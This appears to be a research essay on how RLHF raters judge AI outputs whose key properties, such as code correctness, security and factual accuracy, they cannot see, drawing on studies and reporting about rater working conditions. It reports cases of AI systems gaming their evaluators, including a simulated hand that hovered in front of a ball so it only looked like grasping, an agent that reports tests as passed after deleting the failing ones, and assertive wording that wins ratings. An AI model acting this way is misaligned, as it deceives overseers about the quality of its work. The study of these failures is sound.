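# Human raters judging AI outputs whose decisive properties they cannot observe

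## What raters are asked to judge and what they can see

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs. Raters, who may be paid contractors, specialists or ordinary users, score or compare the outputs. A second model learns to predict their judgements, and the developer then trains the first model to produce outputs that the second predicts raters will favour. The companies behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini have relied on this method, and they also use raters to decide which of two models is better.

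Raters often have to judge properties they cannot see by reading the output. A program can look right and crash when someone runs it. A fluent paragraph can contain a wrong date, and advice that sounds sensible today can turn out badly in a year. The rater still gives a score, and that score is the only information the training process has about what people want.

### From comparisons to a trained model

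Christiano, Leike and colleagues gave the method roughly its present form in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They wanted to train behaviour that people can recognise but can neither write down as a formula nor demonstrate. For example, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human judgements, which took less than an hour of a person's time, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). Anyone can tell from a video whether a backflip succeeded, and the procedure depends on raters being able to do so.

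In these experiments, a rater watched two clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one, called them equal, or said they could not be compared. The contractors had a task description of a sentence or two and typically took three to five seconds per pair. An algorithm then fitted a reward function, which assigns a number to each moment of behaviour, so that the preferred clips would have higher totals. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which is trial and error in pursuit of a numerical reward, then trained the policy, the model's rule for choosing actions.

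When a rater declared two clips incomparable, the researchers left the pair out of the data, so the system learned nothing from the rater's uncertainty. To allow for mistakes, they assumed a 10% chance that any given answer was random. Random errors average out over many comparisons, but errors that most raters make in the same direction, because they are all looking at the same misleading picture, do not. The fitting procedure cannot distinguish these shared errors from a real preference.

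Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, with a team of about 40 contractors. The researchers first trained GPT-3 to imitate answers that people had written, using about 13,000 prompts. For another set of 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's outputs from best to worst. A ranking of nine outputs yields 36 pairs, and on these pairs the researchers trained a reward model. It assigns a score $r(x,y)$ to an answer $y$ given a prompt $x$, and it treats the gap between two scores as a statement about how people will choose:

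$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two answers have the same score, raters are equally likely to pick either. A gap of one point means that they pick the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time, and a gap of two points means about 88%. The reward model receives only the prompt and the answer, so it has no information about whether the code runs or the cited study exists beyond what the text reveals.

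In the last step the policy answers fresh prompts without any human involvement, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy towards higher scores. Leaving aside an extra term that mixes in ordinary text, the quantity to maximise is the average of

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives answer $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under the imitation-trained model from the first step. The second term penalises drift away from that model. The exact solution is to multiply each of the starting model's probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescale them to sum to one. Ouyang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.02, so a one-point lead in reward multiplies the odds of an answer by $e^{50}$. Real training stops far short of that, but enough optimization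 can turn a 73 to 27 preference among raters into something the policy does almost always. If the 73 were responding to a confident tone, the policy would learn to sound confident in nearly every answer.

Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford used the same solution in 2023 to shorten the process. Since the best policy is a known function of the reward, they rearranged the equation to express the reward in terms of the policy, as $\beta \log (\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that cancels when comparing two answers to the same prompt. Direct preference optimization (DPO) puts that expression into the formula for $P$ above and fits the policy directly to the comparisons, with no separate reward model or trial-and-error stage. This saves considerable computation and engineering, but the comparisons still come from the same raters with the same information, so DPO does not address what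 they could not see.

Contractors typically compare several answers under written instructions, whereas users click a thumb up or down on a single answer without instructions, and most of the time don't click at all. Users do know what the question was for. Ouyang and colleagues concede that their contractors, who had not written the prompts, might misread what the customer wanted. But users usually haven't checked the answer. When Google's chatbot Bard was new, a Google vice president recommended verifying its claims with a Google search and also pointed people to the thumb buttons, according to TechRadar's *Google Bard content should be fact-checked, recommends current Google VP*. A user who clicks before searching is judging how the answer reads, and over-reliance on such feedback contributed to the problems that led OpenAI to withdraw an update to its GPT-4o model in 2025.

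### Hidden properties

A hidden property is one that decides whether an output is good but that the rater cannot determine from the material on the screen in the time allowed. In the interface that Ouyang and colleagues published, for example, raters see the user's instruction, the model's output, a quality scale from 1 to 7, a column of yes/no questions (one is whether the output gives harmful advice) and a running clock. Contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, which the researchers considered high for such a complex task. But agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, because two raters can both be fooled by the same well-written mistake.

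Hidden properties can usefully be sorted by what would reveal them. For code, that means running it, preferably on many inputs, since a program that works on the obvious case can fail on an empty list or a leap year.

Raters need sources to check factual claims. Ouyang and colleagues had raters flag invented information on tasks such as summarising, where the prompt includes the original text and raters can compare the output with it. On those tasks, their trained model, InstructGPT, made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. When a question about history or medicine comes without a source text, a rater who does not know the answer has to look it up.

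Raters judging advice would have to wait to see its results. Early in their project, Ouyang and colleagues asked raters whether an output was "potentially harmful". They dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the output, and replaced it with narrower ones, such as whether the text contained violent content. This is a rare documented case of a developer dropping a question because raters could not observe the answer. The narrower questions are easier to answer mostly because they concern the text itself.

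Agents are models that act over many steps, for instance by searching the web, editing files or sending messages, and then report back. An agent may report that all tests passed, but a rater would need a record of the process to know whether the agent ran them or deleted the ones that failed.

A single answer can contain parts a rater can check and parts they can't. An answer about a blood-pressure drug might give a dose, which the rater can confirm in a reference work, and a recommendation, whose merit depends on what happens to the patient.

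Some properties are hidden from every rater at the time of rating, such as next year's outcome or steps the system never recorded. Others are hidden only from raters who lack the time or expertise to check them. A programmer with a free hour could run the code, and a pharmacist would already know the dose. More time, more money and better-qualified raters will help in these cases, but when no rater could observe the property, the developer has to change what the rater sees or when they see it.

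The best-known example comes from the 2017 work. OpenAI reported that a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to grasp objects instead learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object (a ball, in the published clip), so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The raters saw a flat image, in which a hand in front of a ball can look much the same as a hand around it. They therefore approved of the hovering hand, and hovering is presumably much easier to learn than grasping. The policy didn't need any concept of a rater, or of fooling one, to learn this, because its reward went up when the image looked right.

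OpenAI fixed the problem by drawing thick white lines in the scene so that raters could judge depth, rather than by hiring better raters or telling the existing ones to concentrate. The simulator had contained the hand's position all along, but the raters' view of the scene did not show it. In the general set-up of Christiano and colleagues, the reward function takes in the agent's own readings and actions, while the human sees a video. The reward function's inputs may well have included the numbers needed to distinguish a grasp from a hover, but the human labels gave it no reason to use them. Later theorists have made this exact with a formal model of what a rater believes on seeing a given picture. OpenAI published only an animation and a short description, with no figures on how often raters were fooled, so the case shows that this can happen but not how common it is.

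Economists have long classified goods by when, if ever, a buyer can judge their quality. In 1970, Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, which a shopper can judge before paying, from experience goods, which he can judge only by using them. The cut of a dress is a search quality, and the taste of canned tuna is an experience quality. In 1973, Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after use, at least not at a reasonable cost. A patient who has had his appendix removed may or may not feel better, but either way he doesn't learn whether the operation was necessary. The layout and tone of a chatbot's answer are search qualities, and whether its code works is an experience quality for the person who runs it. Much medical or legal advice is closer to a credence good. But the contractor rating these answers is not the buyer. He never runs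 the code or follows the advice, so he can't judge experience goods any better than credence goods.

### Instructions and time limits

How much stays hidden from raters in practice depends on how the developer and its suppliers set up the job. The best-documented case is Google, which hires most of its raters through outside firms. *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* (Alba, 2023) described internal documents with convoluted instructions and deadlines as short as three minutes for auditing an answer. Google told raters to make sure that responses contained no inaccurate or misleading information, based on their "current knowledge or quick web search". It also told them that they "do not need to perform a rigorous fact check" when judging helpfulness. In one worked example, an answer dated the Michael Jackson film *Moonwalker* to 1983, five years too early. The guidelines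 treated the error as minor, which seems fair for a general question about who Michael Jackson is.

Another example in the same instructions concerned evidence that a rater could use to determine the right dose of lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure. An error in the dose would be serious. Someone who knows where to look can easily verify it, but contractors told Alba that they assessed answers on medication doses and state laws without specific expertise. Raters therefore lacked the time and skill to judge accuracy, and Google and its suppliers were responsible for fixing that. Google replied that some of the worried raters may have been rating tone or presentation rather than accuracy, that ratings "don't directly impact the output of our models", and that it had other ways of promoting accuracy. It also disputed rater Ed Stackhouse's claim that an automated system flagged people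 for taking too long.

Until December 2024, the guidelines for contractors at GlobalLogic, one of the outside firms rating Gemini, Bard's successor, told them to skip a task if they lacked critical expertise, for example in coding or mathematics. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which relays reporting by TechCrunch, gives the new wording: "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Raters were to rate the parts they understood and add a note that they lacked knowledge of the subject. They could still skip a task if much of the information was missing or if the content was harmful and required a consent form. Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* gives the example of a contractor with no scientific background, who could previously skip a niche question about cardiology but now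 had to score the answer.

Google argued in its defence that raters give useful feedback on style and format as well as content, and that the new wording asks them to rate only what they understand. This is partly reasonable, since someone who knows no cardiology can notice that an answer is badly organised. But the parts a layman understands are the visible ones, and if the scores reach a training set without the raters' notes, a neat answer with a wrong dose looks like a good answer. It is not public whether Google kept the notes attached to the scores.

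Google added, much as it had in 2023, that ratings do not directly affect its algorithms but in aggregate help it measure how well its systems work. It is hard to know what "directly" excludes, since ratings in RLHF also affect the model only through a reward model. Even if Google uses ratings only for measurement, they still influence which version of a system looks better, so an error hidden from raters can survive that way too.

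Raters' complaints were much the same in September 2025. *It Turns Out That Google's AI Is Being Trained by an Army*, Tangermann's summary of a Guardian report from that month, describes raters without special expertise checking answers on astrophysics and medicine under tight deadlines and changing guidelines. One rater was under pressure to work faster on material about chemotherapy for bladder cancer. She pictured a newly diagnosed patient in a parked car, searching for the text that she, the rater, had on her screen. Google again said that the ratings did not directly affect its models.

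Interviews with unhappy workers cannot show how typical such conditions are, but *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* offers somewhat broader evidence. For this report, the union of workers at Google's parent company (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States between April and July 2025. Of these, 69% had to meet an estimated time per task, and more than half of that group felt the time was often too short to do the task accurately. One fact-checker had five minutes per task, all day. A former worker on the Outlier platform described having five minutes to read an essay-length text, grade it and write feedback. Another worker said that anyone who took ten minutes over a five-minute task was paid for five, so any extra time spent checking was unpaid.

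In the survey, 87% of respondents reported regularly receiving tasks for which they lacked adequate training, but this includes people to whom it happened about once a month. 46% said it happened several times a week or more. AWU-CWA and TechEquity recruited through social media and worker networks, which probably attracted people with grievances, and not all respondents rated chatbots. For those reasons, I would not treat 46% as an estimate for the industry.

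### Experts, rubrics and automated graders

Developers have since moved part of the work to people who know the subject. 凤凰网's Chinese-language feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) traces the change to an industry worry that chatbots trained on ratings had become good at sounding clever but were still too unreliable to be of much use. Software was the exception, because a machine can check whether code compiles and prints what it should. No such test exists for a financial analysis or a piece of advertising copy, so AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to write tests for such work.

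The test is a rubric, a detailed list of what a good answer must contain. One worker in the feature, Katya, a former journalist and marketing writer, joined several hundred people who wrote sample questions, ideal answers and the criteria for judging them. Each task took hours, and other workers then reviewed the result. Her employer, Mercor, pays some 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $130 each, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). A separate set of graders may then apply the criteria. Mercor's job advertisement *JSON-fluent & Rubrics Expert* offers $50 to $175 an hour for assessing model outputs against a defined rubric.

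Rubrics help when raters lack the skill to judge a property themselves. If a pharmacist has written the correct dose into the rubric, a grader who knows no pharmacology can see whether the answer matches it. But the grader's judgement is then only as good as the rubric, and a pharmacist cannot write down in advance how a particular patient will fare. Hiring experts also doesn't guarantee that they will get questions in their field. A scientist with a PhD told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that her employer had recruited biology specialists but, apart from one task, gave them the same work as everyone else.

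Some raters expect software to take over the grading. In the union survey, 36% believed that they were training AI to do their own jobs. A Wired report, as Outlook Business recounts it, alleged that GlobalLogic was using human raters to train Google's AI system, which could ultimately replace them. An automated grader is faster and has no paid time limit. But if it learns from the scores of raters who had three minutes and no training in pharmacology, and is given only the text they saw, it will reproduce their guesses about the dose.

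## Code judged by reading it, and what changes when raters can run it

Whether a program works is one of the easier hidden properties to uncover, since a rater with the right software can run it. But raters often have only the text. On Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors vote between answers from two anonymous models, code appears as a block of text like any other answer. Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025) argue in *BigCodeArena* that this works well enough for ordinary prose, but that people often misjudge code they have not run.

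To judge code by reading it, a rater has to do the computer's work. He picks an input, follows the value of each variable from line to line and sees what comes out, then starts again with another input. Even a patient rater can pick the wrong inputs, because when the writer of a program has forgotten a case, no line on the page shows it. Clear names, a tidy layout and helpful comments are visible at a glance, whether or not the code works. Here is a short function in the programming language Python:

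```python
def dominant_pair(word):
    """Return the most common pair of adjacent letters.
    If several pairs tie, return the first alphabetically."""
    counts = {}
    for i in range(len(word) - 1):
        pair = word[i:i+2]
        counts[pair] = counts.get(pair, 0) + 1
    return max(counts, key=counts.get)
```

For "banana" the function correctly returns "an", because "an" and "na" both occur twice and "an" comes first in the alphabet. For "tartar" it returns "ta", although "ar" also occurs twice and comes first alphabetically. The code doesn't implement the tie-breaking rule in the description. Python's `max` returns the first of the tied pairs it encounters, which for "banana" happens to be the right one. (Changing `max(counts` to `max(sorted(counts)` fixes this, though the function still crashes on a one-letter word.) A rater who runs the function on "banana" sees a correct answer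 and trusts the function more.

Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, gave almost this task to 17 people, mostly students, along with five AI-written solutions, all of them wrong. Everyone could run code, nine with an ordinary run button and eight with an editor that continuously displayed the program's values next to each line. Three of the nine submitted a solution that handled ties wrongly, without noticing the error. One had never run it. The other two had run it on an input with a tie but overlooked the tie, and one of these two had relied on comments that described the code as resolving ties alphabetically. Nobody with the live display made this mistake, but in groups this small the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21).

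Even perfect mental simulation sometimes can't show whether code works, because the deciding fact lies outside the code. A program that fetches the weather must send its request to a particular web address, and a made-up address looks as good as a real one. *SCCGBench* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested six code models on such tasks. Given only a description of what the developer wanted, the best model contacted the right service in the right way 3.76% of the time. Given the correct documentation as well, most of the models managed about 90%. In the vast majority of failures, the model could write a request but chose the wrong service, and a rater can't tell from the code which address is right. The scoring is strict, however, because a call to a different but working weather service also counts as a failure.

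### How often programmers accept wrong code

The most direct recent measurement concerns assertions, which are lines that check a program's result and stop it with an error if the check fails. Some researchers hope developers can review a few AI-written assertions instead of reading all the AI-written code. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) tested this in an online survey of 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professional developers. Participants saw a short function with an assertion about it and decided whether the assertion was correct. They recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones, about the same as random guessing.

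So the false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that raters accept, was 51%. If half of all assertions are correct, an assertion that one of these programmers approves is correct about 59% of the time ($0.739/(0.739+0.510)$), so approval is only weak evidence that an assertion is correct. The programmers' confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong, so it didn't help identify their mistakes. They took 97 seconds on average to accept a wrong assertion and 123 seconds to catch one, which fits the idea that finding an error takes extra work that a hurried rater will skip.

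The widest gap came from a function that returns the sorted elements two lists have in common, without repeats. The wrong assertion computed the common elements without removing repeats, so for the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4] it rejected the correct answer, [1]. 10% of participants recognised this assertion as wrong, while 92% recognised the correct assertion as correct.

Kaufman and colleagues had predicted that plain-English comments would improve people's judgement, but they found no overall benefit, even from accurate comments. When comments left out part of what the assertion checked, people were less accurate than with accurate comments and more confident than with no comment. Programming experience made no detectable difference. The survey used small functions and assertions written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the percentages may not carry over to whole programs or to newer models. Newer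 models would presumably make fewer mistakes, but it's not obvious that the remaining ones would be easier to spot.

Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, showed 18 developers pairs of programs in which one was known to be better from test results, a count of processor instructions or a security scanner. Three developers judged each pair, and the majority vote became the label. Each developer spent an average of 7.8 minutes on a pair, so each label took 23.4 minutes of human work.

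The majority vote was right 84.9% of the time on correctness, 74.9% on speed and 59.7% on security. The correctness score is much higher than the assertion results, but these developers had an easier job. One program in every pair really was better, they could test programs by hand, and a majority vote reduces the effect of individual mistakes.

The low security score mostly reflects ties. The developers called the vulnerable and repaired programs equally secure in 73.9% of the security pairs, and Liu and colleagues gave half a point for each tie. The score implies that the developers were right about 87% of the time when they did choose. Although they usually saw no difference, none of them reported low confidence. For RLHF, missing a difference matters as much as choosing wrongly. If raters see no difference in security, the reward model learns nothing about it from them, and its scores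 depend on whatever else differs between the two programs.

A comment written by a language model can make faulty code sound right. Liu and colleagues trained models to predict which of two programs is better, much as a reward model does, and normally removed the comments partly for this reason. When they put the comments back at test time, one model's accuracy on correctness fell from 63.0% to 59.1% and another's from 59.5% to 53.3%. A later experiment with programming problems directly tested whether a model trained on human ratings learns to write wrong programs that look right.

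Developers who have to live with the code seem choosier. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and 75% said they read every line of AI-written code. These figures reflect how much effort they put in but don't measure how many errors they let through.

### BigCodeArena

Zhuo and colleagues built BigCodeArena on Chatbot Arena so that voters could see programs run. A user types a request, two anonymous models answer, and the system extracts the code from each answer, installs its dependencies and runs it in an isolated environment. Users see the results side by side and can click through a website, play a game, look at a chart or read an error message. They can also edit the code and run it again. The platform shows neither result until both programs have finished, so that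 a faster model gains no advantage. The user then votes for one answer, a tie or "both bad".

The platform supported ten programming languages and eight environments, including several web frameworks and a library for making games. It started in February 2025 with ten models, and in five months Zhuo and colleagues collected 14,123 conversations from more than 500 internet addresses. Most participants were unpaid members of the public, and 15 were volunteers with programming experience. After dropping conversations with fewer than two exchanges or no executed code, the researchers had 4,731 votes. Web design was the largest category at 36%, and games made up 16%, so much of the data concerns programs whose results people can see.

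The researchers then asked 15 AI models to predict whether each human vote was for A, B or a tie, first from the code alone and then with execution results such as logs and screenshots added. The figures below are the percentage of votes each model predicted correctly.

| AI judge | Code only | With execution results |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 58.7 | 66.2 |
| GPT-4o | 54.6 | 63.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.7 | 62.3 |
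| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.7 | 64.1 |
| InternVL3-78B | 57.3 | 46.8 |

Thirteen of the fifteen models improved. The other two, both versions of InternVL3, got worse, and Zhuo and colleagues suspect that some models are not robust enough to handle text and images together. The gains were largest for diagrams, where Qwen2.5-VL-72B went from 56.4% to 76.5%. This makes sense, because it's hard to tell from a diagram's source code whether its labels overlap.

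BigCodeArena varied what the AI judges saw, but the human votes they had to predict all came from conversations in which the code had run. No voter judged a pair from the code and then again after running it, and no second group voted on the same pairs from the code alone. The experiment therefore shows that the votes depended on something most AI judges could not work out from the code. That is good evidence that execution changes what people prefer, but it doesn't show how often execution corrects a mistaken human judgement. The votes may also be wrong, since nobody checked them against a test suite.

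Zhuo and colleagues checked whether other people would vote the same way. Two experienced programmers ran the code from 470 of the conversations, with up to ten minutes for each, and agreed with the original votes 80.4% and 86.0% of the time. Because both ran the code, their agreement doesn't show whether raters who only read it would vote the same way. A rougher comparison uses model rankings. BigCodeArena's ranking had a correlation of 0.68 with Chatbot Arena's ranking for coding questions, where 1 would mean the same order. Some of the difference may come from execution, but the two sites also had different users and requests.

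In 72% of the 5,557 sessions in which the platform recorded clicks and keystrokes, voters interacted for 30 seconds or less. In one published example, a user who had asked for an event planner picked a date, typed a time and a meeting link, and created a test event. The user then complained that the design was boring and asked for more emojis and brighter colours. Half a minute of this kind of testing is enough to reveal a button that doesn't work, but it would probably not reveal that the planner mishandles time zones, and it could not reveal whether a stranger can read the guest list.

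Voting on running programs has since spread. In November 2025 the company behind Chatbot Arena launched Code Arena, where people judge live web applications on functionality, usability and fidelity to the request, according to InfoQ (2025). Arena also records every file a model creates or edits. A person can notice all three criteria while using an application, but the criteria don't include security.

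### Security flaws in working programs

A secure program and an insecure one usually behave identically until someone attacks them. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested whether working code written by AI agents is also secure. They removed the code surrounding 150 real vulnerabilities and asked agents to rewrite it, in three versions of the task ranging from a single function to a large part of the project. The instructions described what the software should do but never mentioned security. One set of hidden tests then checked whether the result worked, and another carried out an actual attack on it.

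The six agents produced working code on 73.6% to 91.3% of the 450 tasks. The best of them, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure on 25.1%, and the others on 16.4% to 24.7%. A user who accepted whatever worked would have accepted the vulnerability most of the time. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) arrived at a similar figure with a different set of tasks: more than 70% of the agents' working code contained flaws that an attacker could exploit. ("Vibe coding" means telling an agent what you want and leaving the code to it.)

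In one case Wu and colleagues describe, the model Kimi-K3 had to rebuild the part of a Java application that imports data from uploaded files. It wrote 207 lines, compiled them, wrote its own tests, and found and fixed a bug involving damaged files. The result passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests. Kimi-K3 had used a standard file parser with its default settings, which let an uploaded file determine what kinds of objects the program creates, and an attacker can abuse that. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol used a restricted version of the same parser. A rater who imported an ordinary file would see both versions work. A rater who read the code would need to know that the parser's default settings are dangerous to notice the flaw, because the line looks normal.

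The agents did best on flaws that careful programming tends to prevent anyway. When the danger was a memory error, such as writing past the end of a list, 34% of the six agents' attempts were working and secure. When security depended on withholding data that a user should not see, the figure was 0.7%. A reader could not point to a mistake in such code, because it breaks a rule that nobody stated.

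Wu and colleagues then added one sentence to the instructions, asking for code that was secure as well as functional. GPT-5.6-Sol's rate of working and secure code rose from about 25% to 46%, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro's hardly changed. They conclude from the remaining failures that models still lack knowledge of secure programming, but GPT-5.6-Sol evidently had some that it did not use unless asked. They suggest that training agents to pass tests may be the cause, which is plausible, though they did not test it. Training on ratings from people who only try the program out would give a model just as little incentive to apply that knowledge.

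These percentages do not apply to software in general. Every task came from a place where a real vulnerability had occurred, and the researchers favoured large projects and complicated repairs when choosing most of them. Ordinary code offers fewer chances to introduce a vulnerability. For raters, the important result is that passing the functional tests was such weak evidence of security.

### Code that passes its tests but isn't fit to merge

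Software projects also care whether others can understand and change the code later. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) tests how well automated checks capture this. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems reported to open-source projects. The benchmark marks a solution as correct if it passes the project's tests. METR recruited four maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, from three of the benchmark's projects. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes without being told whether a person or a model had written them.

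Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of these. Measured against that rate, about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests were not good enough to merge, and maintainers scored the models an average of 24 percentage points lower than the automated grader did. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The models also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally get comments and try again.

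The maintainers rejected some changes over style or a project's conventions. They rejected others because they found that the change broke other code or didn't solve the original problem, even though it had passed the tests. They found these faults without the projects' usual automated checks, which METR could not keep running on old versions of the code. So reading can uncover faults that running the code has missed, at least when the reader knows the project well. A contractor who has never worked on scikit-learn, one of the three projects, would first have to learn what its maintainers already know.

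## Factual claims judged without sources

A rater can test a program by running it, but to check the claim that a treaty dates from 1951, he has to find a source, decide whether it is reliable and read enough of it to be sure that it concerns the same treaty. A 300-word answer can easily contain 20 claims, and a rater with three minutes, the shortest limit in Google's documents, would have nine seconds for each. So he looks up at most two and guesses about the rest.

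He can guess from what he already knows. Where that runs out, he still sees how confident the wording is, how long and detailed the answer is, and whether it cites anything. Going by such signs is sensible as long as they are more common in true answers than in false ones. Bayes' rule determines how much a sign should count:

$$\frac{P(\text{true}\mid\text{sign})}{P(\text{false}\mid\text{sign})}=\frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})}\times\frac{P(\text{sign}\mid\text{true})}{P(\text{sign}\mid\text{false})}$$

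Suppose 70% of a model's answers are true, and it uses confident wording in 90% of the true ones and 85% of the false ones. A confident answer is then true 71% of the time, compared with 70% for all answers, so the wording should hardly affect the rating. Raters go wrong when they give a sign much more weight than this kind of comparison justifies.

Prior knowledge is of limited help in judging factual claims. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people in the United States questions with a language model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. Some participants got multiple-choice exam questions, and others got trivia questions and were told not to look anything up. Those with exam questions then chose an answer themselves, and 82% of the time they chose the model's. When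 they chose a different answer, they were right in 33% of cases, and the model was right in 39%.

Steyvers and colleagues measured how well people distinguished right answers from wrong ones by taking every pair of one right and one wrong answer and counting how often a participant had given the right one the higher probability. Guessing would score 0.5, and participants averaged 0.59 to 0.60. The models' internal probabilities, which participants did not see, scored 0.75 to 0.78 on the same test, so they contained information about the models' reliability that the models' explanations did not convey. The researchers chose many questions on which the models were uncertain, and the models got only 50% to 63% right, so the task was harder than ordinary use. Raters have done better elsewhere. Unassisted raters in a Google DeepMind study reached 75.1% accuracy, and human agreement on pairs of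 long factual answers from a test set called LongFact is about 77%.

### Confident wording

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested how the tone of answers affects the errors that raters report. Five models wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. A hidden instruction told them to sound cautious and unsure, or authoritative and persuasive, or to use simple or complex language. Crowdworkers then marked the errors in each answer. The researchers checked a sample of 300 answers for each type of error themselves to estimate the true rate. The table gives the percentage of answers in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

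| Style requested | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 | 20.3 |
| Cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 |
| Assertive | 2.2 | 24.6 |
| Simple | 5.1 | 25.0 |
| Complex | 4.4 | 18.6 |

The crowdworkers reported the most errors in the cautious answers, although the researchers found the fewest there. In the assertive answers, they reported errors at less than a tenth of the researchers' rate. Tone therefore made them too lenient overall and misled them about which style was more accurate. The cautious answers probably contained fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

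The percentages in the researchers' column are uncertain because each rests on few errors and the researchers knew what they were testing. If the sample of 300 was spread evenly, each style had about 60 answers and between 6 and 15 errors. But the crowdworkers' rate is far below the researchers' for every style except the cautious one, and relabelling a few answers would not close gaps that large.

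The instructions told crowdworkers to check facts with Wikipedia or Google. They earned £0.60 for each pair of answers, and the median pay came to more than £13 an hour, which implies that a typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time they had to check both answers for seven kinds of error, so most of them can't have searched for much.

Another part of the study suggests that other flaws affect accuracy ratings even when raters are asked about accuracy separately. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters an answer that the model had written for a different prompt. Raters correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as less factual, even though they were told to judge facts regardless of the request. The researchers suspect that a bad first impression affected their other ratings. When a different group gave each answer a single score for overall quality, refusing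 the request lowered the score the most, and factual errors lowered it much less.

Quality scores also rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68), though better answers may sound more assertive. Hosking and colleagues noticed that Llama 2, a model trained with RLHF, was more assertive than Command at the same level of quality. They call this preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness more than quality. The evidence is weak because the two models differed in many other ways.

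Later work has confirmed that people respond strongly to confident wording. In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models begin their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", regardless of the models' internal confidence. Participants' estimates of the chance that an answer was correct rose with each step up in stated confidence, for all three models and both kinds of question.

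Whether raters should trust a confidently worded answer more depends on the model. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) compared the accuracy of answers with strong, moderate and weak wording on exam questions. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate when it used emphatic phrases, but two Llama models showed no significant difference. Models indicate their accuracy better when asked directly how confident they are. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) reports a clear link between stated confidence and accuracy, although the stated confidence was biased. So a model may be able to estimate its reliability fairly well, yet word its right and wrong answers in much the same way.

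Trusting a model's wording would be a good strategy if the wording matched the model's confidence. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the ratings from their second experiment in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence. In this subset, people were better at distinguishing right from wrong answers but did not choose better answers themselves, presumably because knowing that a model is unsure doesn't tell you which of the other options is correct. Training on ratings that favour a confident tone would tend to undo any match between wording and confidence.

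### Length and detail

Steyvers and colleagues also varied the length of the explanations. For one model, the long version had a median of 115 words, the short version had 34, and a third version gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure". Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer but didn't help them tell whether it was right. On the measure where guessing scores 0.5, participants averaged 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

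A rater may take an answer's length as a sign that nothing in it is wrong, but longer answers can be less likely to be entirely correct. If each claim has a 95% chance of being true and errors are independent, an answer with five claims is entirely correct 77% of the time and one with 20 claims 36% of the time. The longer answer may still be more useful, since it contains 19 true claims on average.

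In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), three academics who study communication technology scored answers from four chatbots in three rounds and added comments. The researchers considered one answer clear and complete, but an evaluator complained that "the data is not fully justified as the response is too brief." The evaluators often asked for details the question had not requested and rarely objected to irrelevant ones. One chatbot answered a question about delayed buses in 386 words and another in 1,551, but the researchers found no matching difference in quality.

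The three evaluators answered separate questions about correctness, depth, relevance and other qualities, but their comments mixed these up. For example, they wrote about depth under correctness. Oliveira and colleagues conclude that a general feeling about the answer determined many of the scores. This can illustrate how people judge but not how common the habit is, because there were only three evaluators and the researchers inferred their motives from brief, sometimes contradictory comments. The conclusion fits Hosking and colleagues' finding that an irrelevant answer also seemed less factual.

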